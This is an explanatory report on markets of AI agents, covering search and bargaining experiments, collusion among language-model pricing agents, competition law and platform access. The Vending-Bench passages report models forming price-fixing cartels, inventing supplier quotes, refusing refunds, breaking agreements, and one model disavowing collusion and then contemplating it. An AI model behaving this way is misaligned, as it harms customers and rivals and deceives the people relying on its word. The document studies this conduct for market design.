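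Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced total customer benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not choose better. Newer models may handle long lists better than these 2025 models did.

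All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the two problems are connected. An agent with more search results may start more conversations with unsuitable businesses, and one of those may make the first offer.

A seller in such a market gains more by answering quickly than by improving its product, which resembles the speed race in continuous trading. An operator could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together in random order, as in a sealed auction. The buyer might still favour the first offer listed, but no seller could win that place by answering fast. Bansal and colleagues' results also suggest keeping the list short, so the operator would need a good way to choose which sellers to include.

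### Trading for real people

Anthropic has run two markets in which agents traded its employees' belongings. In *Project Deal*, each participant told Claude what to sell, the asking price and how to negotiate. Their agents then posted listings, bargained in workplace chat channels and made deals, and the employees met to exchange the goods. Some channels used only Claude Opus, while others mixed it with the weaker Claude Haiku.

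Items sold by Opus, the stronger model, fetched $3.64 more than those sold by Haiku. In one case, Opus sold a bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale, according to Chen and colleagues. People with a weak agent may therefore not know they are losing money, which makes complaints a poor way for an operator to find out.

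In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices gave away books. Each had a short chat with Claude about their tastes, and their agent then looked for a book they would like. Participants also ranked ten books, and the agents correctly predicted which of two books a person would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses.

Chen and colleagues report on a market with 201 participants. The swaps scored 0.55 by participants' own rankings, when 0.89 was possible. Imprecise information about participants' preferences accounted for 85% of the shortfall. A better auction would not have fixed this, because any auction can only use the preferences it receives. When Anthropic re-ran the market with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

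Chen and colleagues, citing *Project Swap*, note that the first live agent marketplaces combine tests of agents with rules on registration, rate limits and failed deals, though they do not describe the rules in detail. Rate limits cap how many messages or offers an agent may send in a given time. Where buyers favour early offers, a limit would stop one seller from contacting every buyer at once, but a fast seller could still reach a particular buyer first.

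Market rules have to cover agents that agree to a trade and then do not complete it. In the code-review market, the operator might return the client's money and offer the job to the next-best bidder. It might also deduct a penalty from the reviewer's deposit, because otherwise an agent could win more jobs than it can do and keep only the most profitable. Registration makes the penalty harder to escape.

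### Which rules from human markets carry over

In simulations, several familiar rules worked among agents much as they do among people. In AI-Work, where the platform can measure quality perfectly, revealing past prices lowered prices, and paying for quality encouraged training. In Diagon, agents formed repeat partnerships far more often than they would by chance.

Revealing agents' identities worked less well. When Liu and colleagues let agents see which model family their partners belonged to, trade between families fell from 86% to 67% of all trade. With five agents in each of the five families, random pairing would give about 83%. Agents therefore strongly preferred their own family only when they could identify it. Liu and colleagues argue that this preference splits the market and wastes the benefits of specialisation, so they favour anonymity.

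However, hiding the model makes it harder for a client to get independent second opinions on a piece of code, because the reviewers need to run on different models. The operator could keep model families hidden during bidding but still make sure that a client who hires three reviewers gets three different models.

Unexpectedly, telling agents to be honest increased disputes, even more than telling them to be adversarial did, and reduced contractors' pay. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra disputes to honest judgements of poor work. But buyers in the original version paid nearly full price for some failed work, so at least some of the extra disputes may have been justified. Telling agents to collaborate lowered the quality of their work, and adversarial instructions mainly made them trade more within their own families.

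Liu and colleagues suggest that such rules fail because agents lack the social context and face-to-face contact that support them among people. The evidence is weak. They ran the original market three times, with dispute rates between 40% and 44%, but ran each variation only once. Their statistical tests compare individual agents, but agents in the same market affect one another, so 25 agents in one market provide much less evidence than 25 separate markets would. The fall in trade between families is large enough to take seriously, but an operator should repeat the experiment with its own agents before deciding to hide their models.

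## Price-fixing among competing agents

An auction gets the client a low price only if the bidders compete. The three code reviewers in the earlier auction example could instead all bid close to the client's full budget and take turns winning. This is collusion, which is coordination among competitors that keeps prices above the competitive level, with or without an explicit agreement. The reviewers could arrange it by message, but sellers who meet often enough can sustain it just by watching one another's prices.

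### How high prices last without an agreement

A seller that undercuts its rivals wins customers today, but the rivals may then cut their prices too. A seller's daily profit is *C* when everyone keeps prices high, *D* on the day it undercuts the others, and *N* once everyone competes. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a dollar tomorrow is worth today.

If the price war never ends, undercutting gains *D* − *C* once and loses *C* − *N* on every later day. Those later losses are worth (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) × (*C* − *N*) today, and the sum in brackets equals δ ÷ (1 − δ). High prices can therefore last when

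*D* − *C* ≤ δ ÷ (1 − δ) × (*C* − *N*)

or, rearranged, when δ is at least (*D* − *C*) ÷ (*D* − *N*).

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives profits for a simulated market with four sellers. If those profits are multiplied by 100 and read as dollars a day, each seller earns $20 when all four charge the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, and $8 when they compete. A seller that cuts its price from $2.05 to $1.50 while the others hold theirs earns $34. It gains $14 once, then loses $12 a day if the others respond with a permanent price war. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later losses are worth only $12, so undercutting is profitable. At 0.95 they are worth $228, so undercutting is unprofitable. The two outcomes are equal at a discount factor of 14 ÷ 26, or about 0.54. At 0.95, a price war of just two days is enough to deter undercutting, because it costs the seller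 about $22, more than the $14 it gained.

The threat is weaker when a price cut may go unnoticed. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, multiply the loss by the chance that the rival detects the cut. If that chance is one in ten, the threshold in Lee's market rises from 0.54 to 0.92.

Agents that change prices every few minutes have little reason to discount the next period, which favours collusion. Frequent replacement makes collusion harder to sustain. If an agent has a 50% chance of being shut down before the next period and no stake in its successor's profits, its discount factor is at most 0.5, and it would undercut its competitors.

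High prices can last when the condition holds, but sellers won't necessarily reach them. If every seller expects the others to compete, low prices are stable too. Only experiments can show which outcome a given kind of agent tends to reach.

### From learning programs to language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* that simple learning programs can settle above the competitive price without communicating or being told to cooperate. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how profitable each price is in the long run and sometimes tries another price at random. When one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. Tran and Yu (2026) reran this market in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and found that the programs captured 86% of the extra profit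 available from collusion.

Economists questioned whether firms would use Q-learning, because it takes a long time to train and rivals can exploit it. Research that Lee summarises provides some evidence from a real market, though not about Q-learning in particular. It found that German petrol stations' margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

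Language models can set prices without special training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 periods. Each unit cost $1, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92. Each agent received the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for itself to use in the next period. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, explain how demand worked, or identify the rival as a computer.

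Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. One version added that agents should not do anything to undermine profitability, and agents given it earned profits close to a monopolist's. The other added that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more, and agents given it charged $1.69 on average. Telling agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit left the average price almost unchanged, although in theory less patient sellers collude less. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents given the first version charged $1.79 on average.

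Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war helps keep prices high. They reset markets to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by about 4 cents on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

A firm could end up with a colluding agent by keeping whichever instructions earn the most. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automated process rewrote agents' instructions to increase profit. The agents' prices became steadier, their profits moved closer to the monopoly level, and the behaviour carried over to new markets. Models can also collude through rules they choose in advance. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), people and language models each picked a complete pricing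 rule before trading began. GLM-5, with its reasoning mode on, reached higher prices than any group of people or any other model.

### Whether rivals punish a price cut

High prices alone do not prove that agents are enforcing them. An agent might have misjudged the market, and a newcomer could undercut it without retaliation. Fish and colleagues found that when one agent's price fell by 10 cents, the other's tended to fall by at most about 1 cent in the next period, and they read this as a sign of punishment. But Tran and Yu calculate that a seller that cares only about current profit would respond to a 10-cent cut by lowering its own price by about 3 or 4 cents. The two estimates come from different methods, but a 1-cent response is weak evidence that anyone is enforcing a cartel.

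Tran and Yu test directly whether agents punish price cuts. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compare the rival's next price with its price in the original market. If both agents charge $1.81 and one drops to $1.63, a rival that also drops to $1.63 has matched the cut in full. Q-learning programs responded with cuts about 1.3 times as large as the forced one and made cutting unprofitable. Of nine language models given only instructions and no further training, GPT-5.2 alone punished price cuts, and only two of its eight sessions had looked like a cartel.

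Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep prices high but not to punish price cuts. Against a rival that undercut it, the model learned to match the cuts. They then paired each agent with a copy of itself, and both pairs earned 96% of the extra profit from collusion. Cutting the price was still profitable in the first pair but lost money in the second, although the second result held in only four of nine training runs.

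A market operator might be able to bring prices down in a market like the first pair's just by admitting one aggressive newcomer. In a market like the second pair's, the existing agents would match the newcomer's price cuts, and it might decide to join the price-fixing.

### More sellers and different models

Collusion usually gets harder as the number of sellers grows, because each has more customers to win by undercutting. Keppo and colleagues tested this with copies of a DeepSeek model told to be patient. They compared every result with the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The table gives the right benchmarks for each number of sellers, calculated from their demand formula.

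| Sellers | Competitive price | Price the agents reached | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.80 | $1.92 |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 4 | $1.33 | $1.63 | $2.05 |
| 5 | $1.31 | $1.51 | $2.10 |

With three agents, prices reached the full monopoly level. With four, they ended about 23% above the competitive price, not 11% as Keppo and colleagues report. With five, prices never settled, and the figure used here is the lowest price in the last period, which was about 15% above the competitive price. Adding sellers therefore lowered prices, but by less than the original comparison suggests.

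Some differences between the two sellers also lowered prices. When one agent valued only current profit, the average price fell from $1.80 to $1.62. When one agent could not see its rival's past prices, it fell to $1.58. Pairing a large model with a smaller one barely changed the price, because the large model set a high price and the small one followed.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that variety among agents makes collusion fragile, but Lee's results suggest that variety among vendors is not enough. Lee put four inexpensive models, with reasoning at its lowest setting, into markets of four sellers and ran each combination 20 times. Sellers in all-Claude markets captured 79% of the extra profit from collusion, compared with 72% in all-Gemini markets and 24% in all-DeepSeek markets. Sellers in all-GPT markets captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove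 customers away. On average, markets with two models were about as collusive as markets with one. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

In the mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices and held them up, but DeepSeek and Claude followed at a few cents less and took more of the profit. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. A regulator that punished the first seller to raise prices would miss the sellers that gained most.

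### Price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena

The agents in these pricing studies could communicate only through prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could also send one another messages. They did not always collude well, and they often earned less profit in sessions with more collusion.

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, gives agents even more freedom. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, and can email its rivals, trade with them and send them money. Agents are instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. According to TechFeed, there is a channel for reports to the management, but the final balance is the only score, so price-fixing hurts an agent's score only if somebody acts on a report.

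In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel. According to Claude World, all three rivals joined and agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions only one rival and an agreement on bottled water.

In April, GPT-5.5 earned more in the Arena than Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 invented price quotes in negotiations with suppliers and refused every refund. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and refunded all its customers, but it took part in price cartels. An agent could therefore win without being dishonest to customers and suppliers, and one that treats them well may still fix prices with its competitors.

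Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five runs in June in which Opus 4.8 competed with GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

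Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". An agent's statement that it will not collude therefore does not guarantee that it won't. Fable 5 also finished last in the Arena, behind both models it had tried to recruit.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes. The cut reduced its margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64. If 300 customers had been split evenly among the three machines and all switched to the cheapest, Sol's profit would have risen from $65 to $192.

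TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but TechFeed attributes that figure to a separate test in which Opus 5 ran a business without rivals.

These runs show that, when profit is the only goal, current models will propose, accept and break price agreements, but not how often they would do so in a market with penalties. There were few runs, and GPT-5.5's behaviour changed between April and June.

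### Why some agents fix prices and others undercut

The repeated-game condition explains part of the difference. In Keppo and colleagues' work, two agents that valued only current profit settled at the competitive price, while two that also valued future profit settled well above it. Sol's decision to undercut its rivals also makes sense if it expected them to respond slowly or not at all.

The information an agent sees may affect prices as much as its patience does. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied what pricing agents saw in the same kind of market. Agents that saw a full list of past prices, including their rival's, kept prices high. Hiding the rival's prices lowered prices, and so did replacing the list with a summary. At least 96% of the agents' notes discussed how the rival might respond when the agents saw full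 lists, compared with at most 6% when they saw summaries without rival prices. With those summaries, the agents mostly looked for whichever price had recently made money. The researchers ran each setting only five times and the results varied widely, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Prices also depend on whether customers care about differences between the products. When every customer buys from the cheapest seller, most ordinary learning programs end up charging little more than cost. Language-model agents with full price histories still kept prices above that level, but by less than when customers cared about product differences.

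Intense competition can ruin sellers even if none of them charges less than a job costs. Suppose a reviewer pays $15 in computing for each job and $300 a month for its tools. If rivals push the price down to $15.10, 100 jobs a month leave only $10 towards the $300. Agents can also misjudge their costs or match a rival's price cut automatically. In another of Agent Bazaar's simulated markets, sellers undercut one another until they became insolvent. An agent that is nearly out of money has little to gain from protecting next month's prices, so one struggling seller can set off a price war among healthy ones.

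An operator might set a minimum price to prevent ruin. But sellers may then treat the minimum as the natural price to charge, which makes it easier for them to stop competing.

### What competition law covers

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Sellers that watch one another and independently keep prices high don't violate it. The European Union's equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. Firms may still adapt to what they see their rivals doing. Agents like those of Fish and colleagues, which never communicated, would probably escape both rules. As of October 2026, both Lee and Tran and Yu describe this as an open problem for competition law.

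A proposal like Sol's is easier to deal with, because an email that suggests a minimum price and a reply that accepts it look like an ordinary price-fixing agreement. It is less clear when the firms behind the agents are responsible for a deal they never knew about. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, warned companies in a May 2026 speech, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm likewise cannot avoid liability on the grounds that an algorithm set its prices.

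Pricing software that competitors share has drawn more enforcement. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords using their private data. The settlement it proposed in November 2025 bars the software from using rivals' private data to set current rents, and allows such data in training only if it is at least a year old. But in 2025 a federal appeals court held that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing program. A California law in force since January 2026 specifically covers shared pricing algorithms, but a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

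### Remedies

A market operator writes the rules, so it can act against price-fixing without proving that the sellers agreed to it. For example, it can reward price cuts by showing customers the cheaper sellers more prominently. *Platform design when sellers use pricing algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies this approach with Q-learning sellers.

A brief reward for undercutting is unlikely to break up a cartel of patient sellers. Suppose prominence raises the profit from undercutting in Lee's market from $34 to $50. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 would then gain $30 on the first day but lose a discounted $228 in the price war that followed. If the operator also kept the price-cutter prominent for long enough that it earned $19 a day during the war instead of $8, the discounted loss would fall to $19, and undercutting would be profitable.

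The operator could also hide rivals' prices, for example by keeping bids sealed and publishing only averages. Results from Bichler and colleagues and from Keppo and colleagues support this, but in AI-Work, revealing past prices lowered bids. The effect of price information may therefore depend on whether agents are already competing hard, so an operator should test it in its own market first.

Given Lee's results, requiring competitors to use different vendors' models looks like a weaker safeguard. Requiring them to use different kinds of program may work better. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, the two never settled on a high price in 1,000 periods, and their prices ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level.

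Replacing a colluding agent may not restore competition either. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small pilot in which pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents colluded in three of five markets. Prices then stayed in the collusive range in all 30 of the following periods when both agents remained, but in only 9 of 30 when one was replaced. Customers were no better off with the replacements, because the newcomers opened near the highest price allowed, which was above the monopoly price.

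Evidence is mixed on whether instructing agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban on collusion in the agents' instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

Firms and operators can also test agents before admitting them. Tran and Yu's forced price cut is a better test than asking an agent about its intentions, because it measures what the agent does. GPT-4 said it would not help sellers collude, but GPT-4 agents kept prices high in Fish and colleagues' experiment. The operator of the code-review market could run candidates against copies of its current reviewers, force one agent to bid low, and see whether the others retaliate. It should also change the currency unit, since an agent whose prices then shift relative to costs is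 probably following a fixed habit. Bichler and colleagues' results mean the test has to use the same price history and memory the agent will have in the real market, and the operator should repeat the test when either changes.

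## Dominant agents and barriers to newcomers

A code reviewer that wins nearly every job can raise its price without coordinating with other sellers, so there will be no emails or retaliation for a regulator to find. Whether this is a problem depends on why clients keep choosing it. The reviewer has earned its position if clients could easily switch to a rival but don't want to, and its position is protected if a cheaper or better rival cannot reach them. An agent that earned its position can also protect it later.

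### Taking every job

The best-regarded agents in AI-Work took more of the work as the limit on simultaneous jobs rose, because an agent that can run any number of copies is never too busy for the next job, as a good human reviewer can be. Chiu and colleagues also tested whether variety in the jobs would spread the work out. They ran a market of 100 simulated agents 20 times and varied the number of skills the jobs required.

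The Gini coefficient measures how unequally work is divided among agents. It is 0 when every agent gets the same amount and close to 1 when one agent gets all of it. In AI-Work, the coefficient was 0.70 with a single skill and 0.24 with 64 skills. A coefficient of 0.70 is what would result if ten of the 100 agents shared 80% of the work equally and the other 90 shared the rest equally. If the top ten shared only 34%, it would be 0.24. Work was spread more evenly with more skills because AI-Work keeps a separate reputation for each skill, so an excellent record in one gives an agent no advantage in another.

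The agents in this test chose their actions at random and were not language models. The inequality therefore came from the market's rules and the agents' differing records. Language models might find empty niches faster, or they might all crowd into the best-paid ones. Local monopolies can also exist when the coefficient is low. If each of 64 skills had its own dominant agent, the work would look evenly spread, but a client who needed one skill would still have only one good seller.

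An operator could instead cap the number of jobs an agent may hold. In AI-Work's test with language models, no agent could take more than three of the 16 jobs posted in each round, or about 19%. The most successful model, GPT-OSS-120B, took 15% of the market, so it might have taken much more without the cap. But under a cap, some clients have to use worse reviewers, and an owner can evade the limit by opening a second account.

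AI-Work also has a gentler rule that helps newcomers. An agent that spends a round training, or whose bids fail, takes a benchmark test that updates its public reputation, so it can build a record without winning jobs. Without this rule, a dominant agent could keep its position without doing anything to exclude its rivals, because they would never get enough work to show that they had improved.

### Better bargaining

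An agent can also gain an advantage by getting better prices. Project Deal, the market in employees' belongings that Anthropic described in April 2026, is one of the few tests of this with real goods. Its 69 participants all came from the company's San Francisco office. Each person's agent received a $100 budget and traded without consulting its owner.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, determined who exchanged what. The four markets produced 782 deals.

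| Measure | Difference with Opus | Chance of a gap this large if the models were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.1 more | 0.1% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Probability that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 37.8% |

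The $2.68 difference is smaller than the $3.64 in the simpler comparison of the two models because it also accounts for which model was buying. Both differences are large given that the median item cost only $12. People in the real market averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, and at that rate a stronger agent would be worth about $14 to each person.

Instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic controlled for asking prices, the instruction had no clear effect on sale prices.

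People with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. But 28 people are too few to settle the question. Even if two-thirds of all users preferred Opus, a test this small would fail to detect it more often than not.

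The experiment is also limited because its participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and both models came from that company. Opus agents may also have picked better opportunities, which would make their effect on prices look larger than it was. Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive, so the gap between the models could be different when agents face firms trying to exploit them.

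In a business, such an advantage could grow. A saving of $2.45 on an average price of about $20 is 12%. If a code reviewer saved the same share of the $15 it spends on computing for each job, its cost would fall to $13.20. It could then underbid its rivals and spend some of the profit on an even better model. A personal agent gains less from bargaining well, because users who can't see the difference have no reason to switch to it. They may keep whichever agent came with their phone.

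### Control of access

A shopper's agent needs access to a platform before it can bargain there. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which users take from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform supplies for use on its own site. The platform's agent is easier to set up and can use data that outsiders never see, but users can't take it to other sites.

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity concerns a bring-your-own agent, the Comet browser, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the agent from the site. A federal appeals court lifted the ban in August. It held that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the computer-hacking law, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court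 ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The court also thought that a ban would "impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports. In September it left the ruling in place.

That ruling has not made Amazon open its site. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, with pop-ups that cite its terms of use, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta replies that Muse can use those details without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* notes that Amazon may still be able to sue companies like Meta for breach of contract.

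Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. Agents don't look at advertisements, as Mint's *Amazon doesn’t want Meta’s AI agent to shop on its site* points out, and Amazon has its own agent, Alexa for Shopping. More than 400 million customers used it in the past year, and chief executive Andy Jassy expects it to be the main agent on the site, according to iProUP's *CEO de Amazon desestima los agentes de compras con IA* (2026). Yet Amazon admits some outsiders. In September it offered merchants a trial version of a plugin that brings their sales data into Claude, according to Westmoreland's *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (2026).

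Other retailers choose their partners too. Meta has agreements with Walmart, Sephora and Best Buy, and The Journal's *Could an AI agent work for you* warns that users could end up with agents that search only a network of corporate partners. A newcomer would then have to negotiate with dozens of shops before it had any customers to offer them. The code-review market has a similar problem, because a reviewer needs access to the site where clients store their code. If that site's owner sells its own reviewer, it can delay rivals' access or charge them for it.

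The companies that own the leading models are also starting to control newcomers' access to users. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot now have directories of outside services that the assistant can use on a user's behalf, and Business Standard's *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app stores* compares the fights over listings and commissions to the early days of smartphones. An open standard lets a developer write one connection that works with several assistants, but each company still decides which services its own assistant presents.

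*The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around those companies' assistants. Many of these products steer users towards other services from the same company. Colville argues that competition restrains agent providers only while dissatisfied users can leave. Von Thun expects users to find agents hard to leave, but concedes that the market is still competitive.

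Suppose a user would need six hours to teach a new agent their preferences and reconnect their accounts, and they value an hour at $20. Switching then costs them $120. If they expect to keep the new agent for two years, it must be worth over $5 a month more to them than their current agent to justify switching.

Agents can be built so that users can change models without losing their data. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, stores the user's memory and connections on the user's own machine and lets the user replace the model with a one-line command. FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, takes this as evidence that the model and the software around it can come from different companies. Much of the difficulty of leaving an agent is therefore a design choice, and a company that already has the users has little reason to make leaving easier.

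### When the threat of entry is enough

A dominant agent may behave well even without actual rivals. Economists call a market contestable if newcomers can enter and leave so cheaply that the incumbent has to price as if they were already there. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed the theory in a 1982 book. It differs from the free-entry model, in which newcomers actually arrive and push prices down.

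Suppose a single reviewer does 1,000 jobs a month at a cost of $15 each and charges $25. A newcomer with the same costs could charge $24, take all the jobs for a month, earn $9,000 and leave when the incumbent cut its price. If entry costs $500 that the newcomer cannot recover, it still makes $8,500, so the incumbent has to keep its price at about $15.50 to deter it. If the unrecoverable cost is $20,000, the newcomer would lose $11,000, and the incumbent can go on charging $25.

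An entry cost protects the incumbent only if a newcomer can't recover the money after leaving the market. Having to rent a model or post a refundable deposit therefore protects the incumbent much less than having to advertise or do months of underpriced work to build a reputation.

The theory also assumes that the newcomer can win customers before the incumbent responds. Human firms may take weeks to change their prices, but an agent can do it in seconds. If the incumbent matches the $24 price within an hour, the newcomer earns about $12.50 instead of $9,000 and never recovers its $500. The incumbent can then raise its price again. An outsider that foresees this will stay away, so fast pricing can protect an incumbent even when entry is cheap. A newcomer could avoid this by signing clients to month-long contracts before it enters.

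Cheap entry doesn't help much if clients can't judge quality. A provider whose clients don't notice they are losing money has little to fear from a better rival. Cheap entry also doesn't help if the incumbent controls the only way to reach clients. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large platforms, is aimed at this last problem. It is meant to keep digital markets "contestable and fair", according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

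### The case for large agents and closed doors

Breaking up a dominant agent's position can make the work worse. Suppose the best code reviewer catches 95% of serious faults and the next best catches 80%. If each of 1,000 code changes contains one such fault, giving every job to the best reviewer leaves 50 faults undetected, while splitting the jobs equally between the two leaves 125.

Safety also costs a large firm less per job. A security team that costs $1 million a year adds 10 cents to each job at a firm that does 10 million jobs a year, and $10 at a firm that does 100,000. A large firm can also pay for its mistakes more easily. Meta offers Muse users up to $1,000 per claim for problems such as damaged or lost purchases, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*.

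Platforms have reasons to be careful about which agents they let in. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox?* reports that when Visa tested 22 models on shopping tasks, they failed in about 43% of runs. More than half of the failures involved buying something that did not meet the customer's requirements. Mistakes in a bank account could cost more. JPMorgan Chase lets outside agents read some customer data but not move money, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has warned that there could be thousands of "rogue agents".

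But a platform that excludes outside agents out of caution often benefits from excluding them too. JPMorgan is piloting its own tool, Smart Cash, which moves customers' money to earn more interest. Outside agents could do the same by moving deposits to other banks, and bank shares came under pressure in September partly because investors feared this, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). A platform whose real concern is safety could publish the standard its own agent meets and admit any outside agent that meets it. That would keep most of the protection, and rivals would know what they had to do to be admitted.

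### Making it easier to leave

Data portability lets users take their records with them. If the user in the earlier example could export their preferences and account settings in a format any agent could read, switching might take one hour instead of six. It would then cost $20, and the user would leave once the old agent was about 83 cents a month worse than the alternative. But a file that describes someone's tastes, contacts and finances is also valuable to a thief. Portability may also help a large company more than a start-up, since people have to trust the agent they move to.

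Users can export only what the agent has recorded about them, not what the company has learned from millions of other people. For search, the European Commission is requiring Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search, from January 2027 at a price set by a formula.

### Opening platforms to rivals

Interoperability rules require a platform to work with competing agents. In October 2025, Meta barred rival AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach WhatsApp users, which left only Meta AI. Meta let the rivals back in March 2026 for a fee, but the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) treats the fee as equivalent to a ban. In June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continues. The order can last up to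 three years, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Meta said it would appeal the EU's order to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents, objecting that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for nothing (*EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents*, The Irish Times, 2026). Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, notes that the Commission had never before set a price of zero in an order under this part of competition law, and has not explained what fee would be lawful. The size of the fee matters because an assistant that earns 2 cents from each reply would be shut out by a 3-cent charge but could pay 1 cent, which might still cover WhatsApp's costs. Free access is simpler to enforce, but if regulators demand it every time, companies will have less reason to build such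 services.

The other order concerns Android, which about 60% of European mobile users have. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out 11 features that Google must open to other assistants free of charge. They include waking the assistant by voice, carrying out tasks inside other apps and running in the background. Google must have most of this in place by August 2027. For the five most sensitive features, Google may admit only assistants that meet privacy and security standards. Independent bodies are involved in certification, and a decision is due within four weeks.

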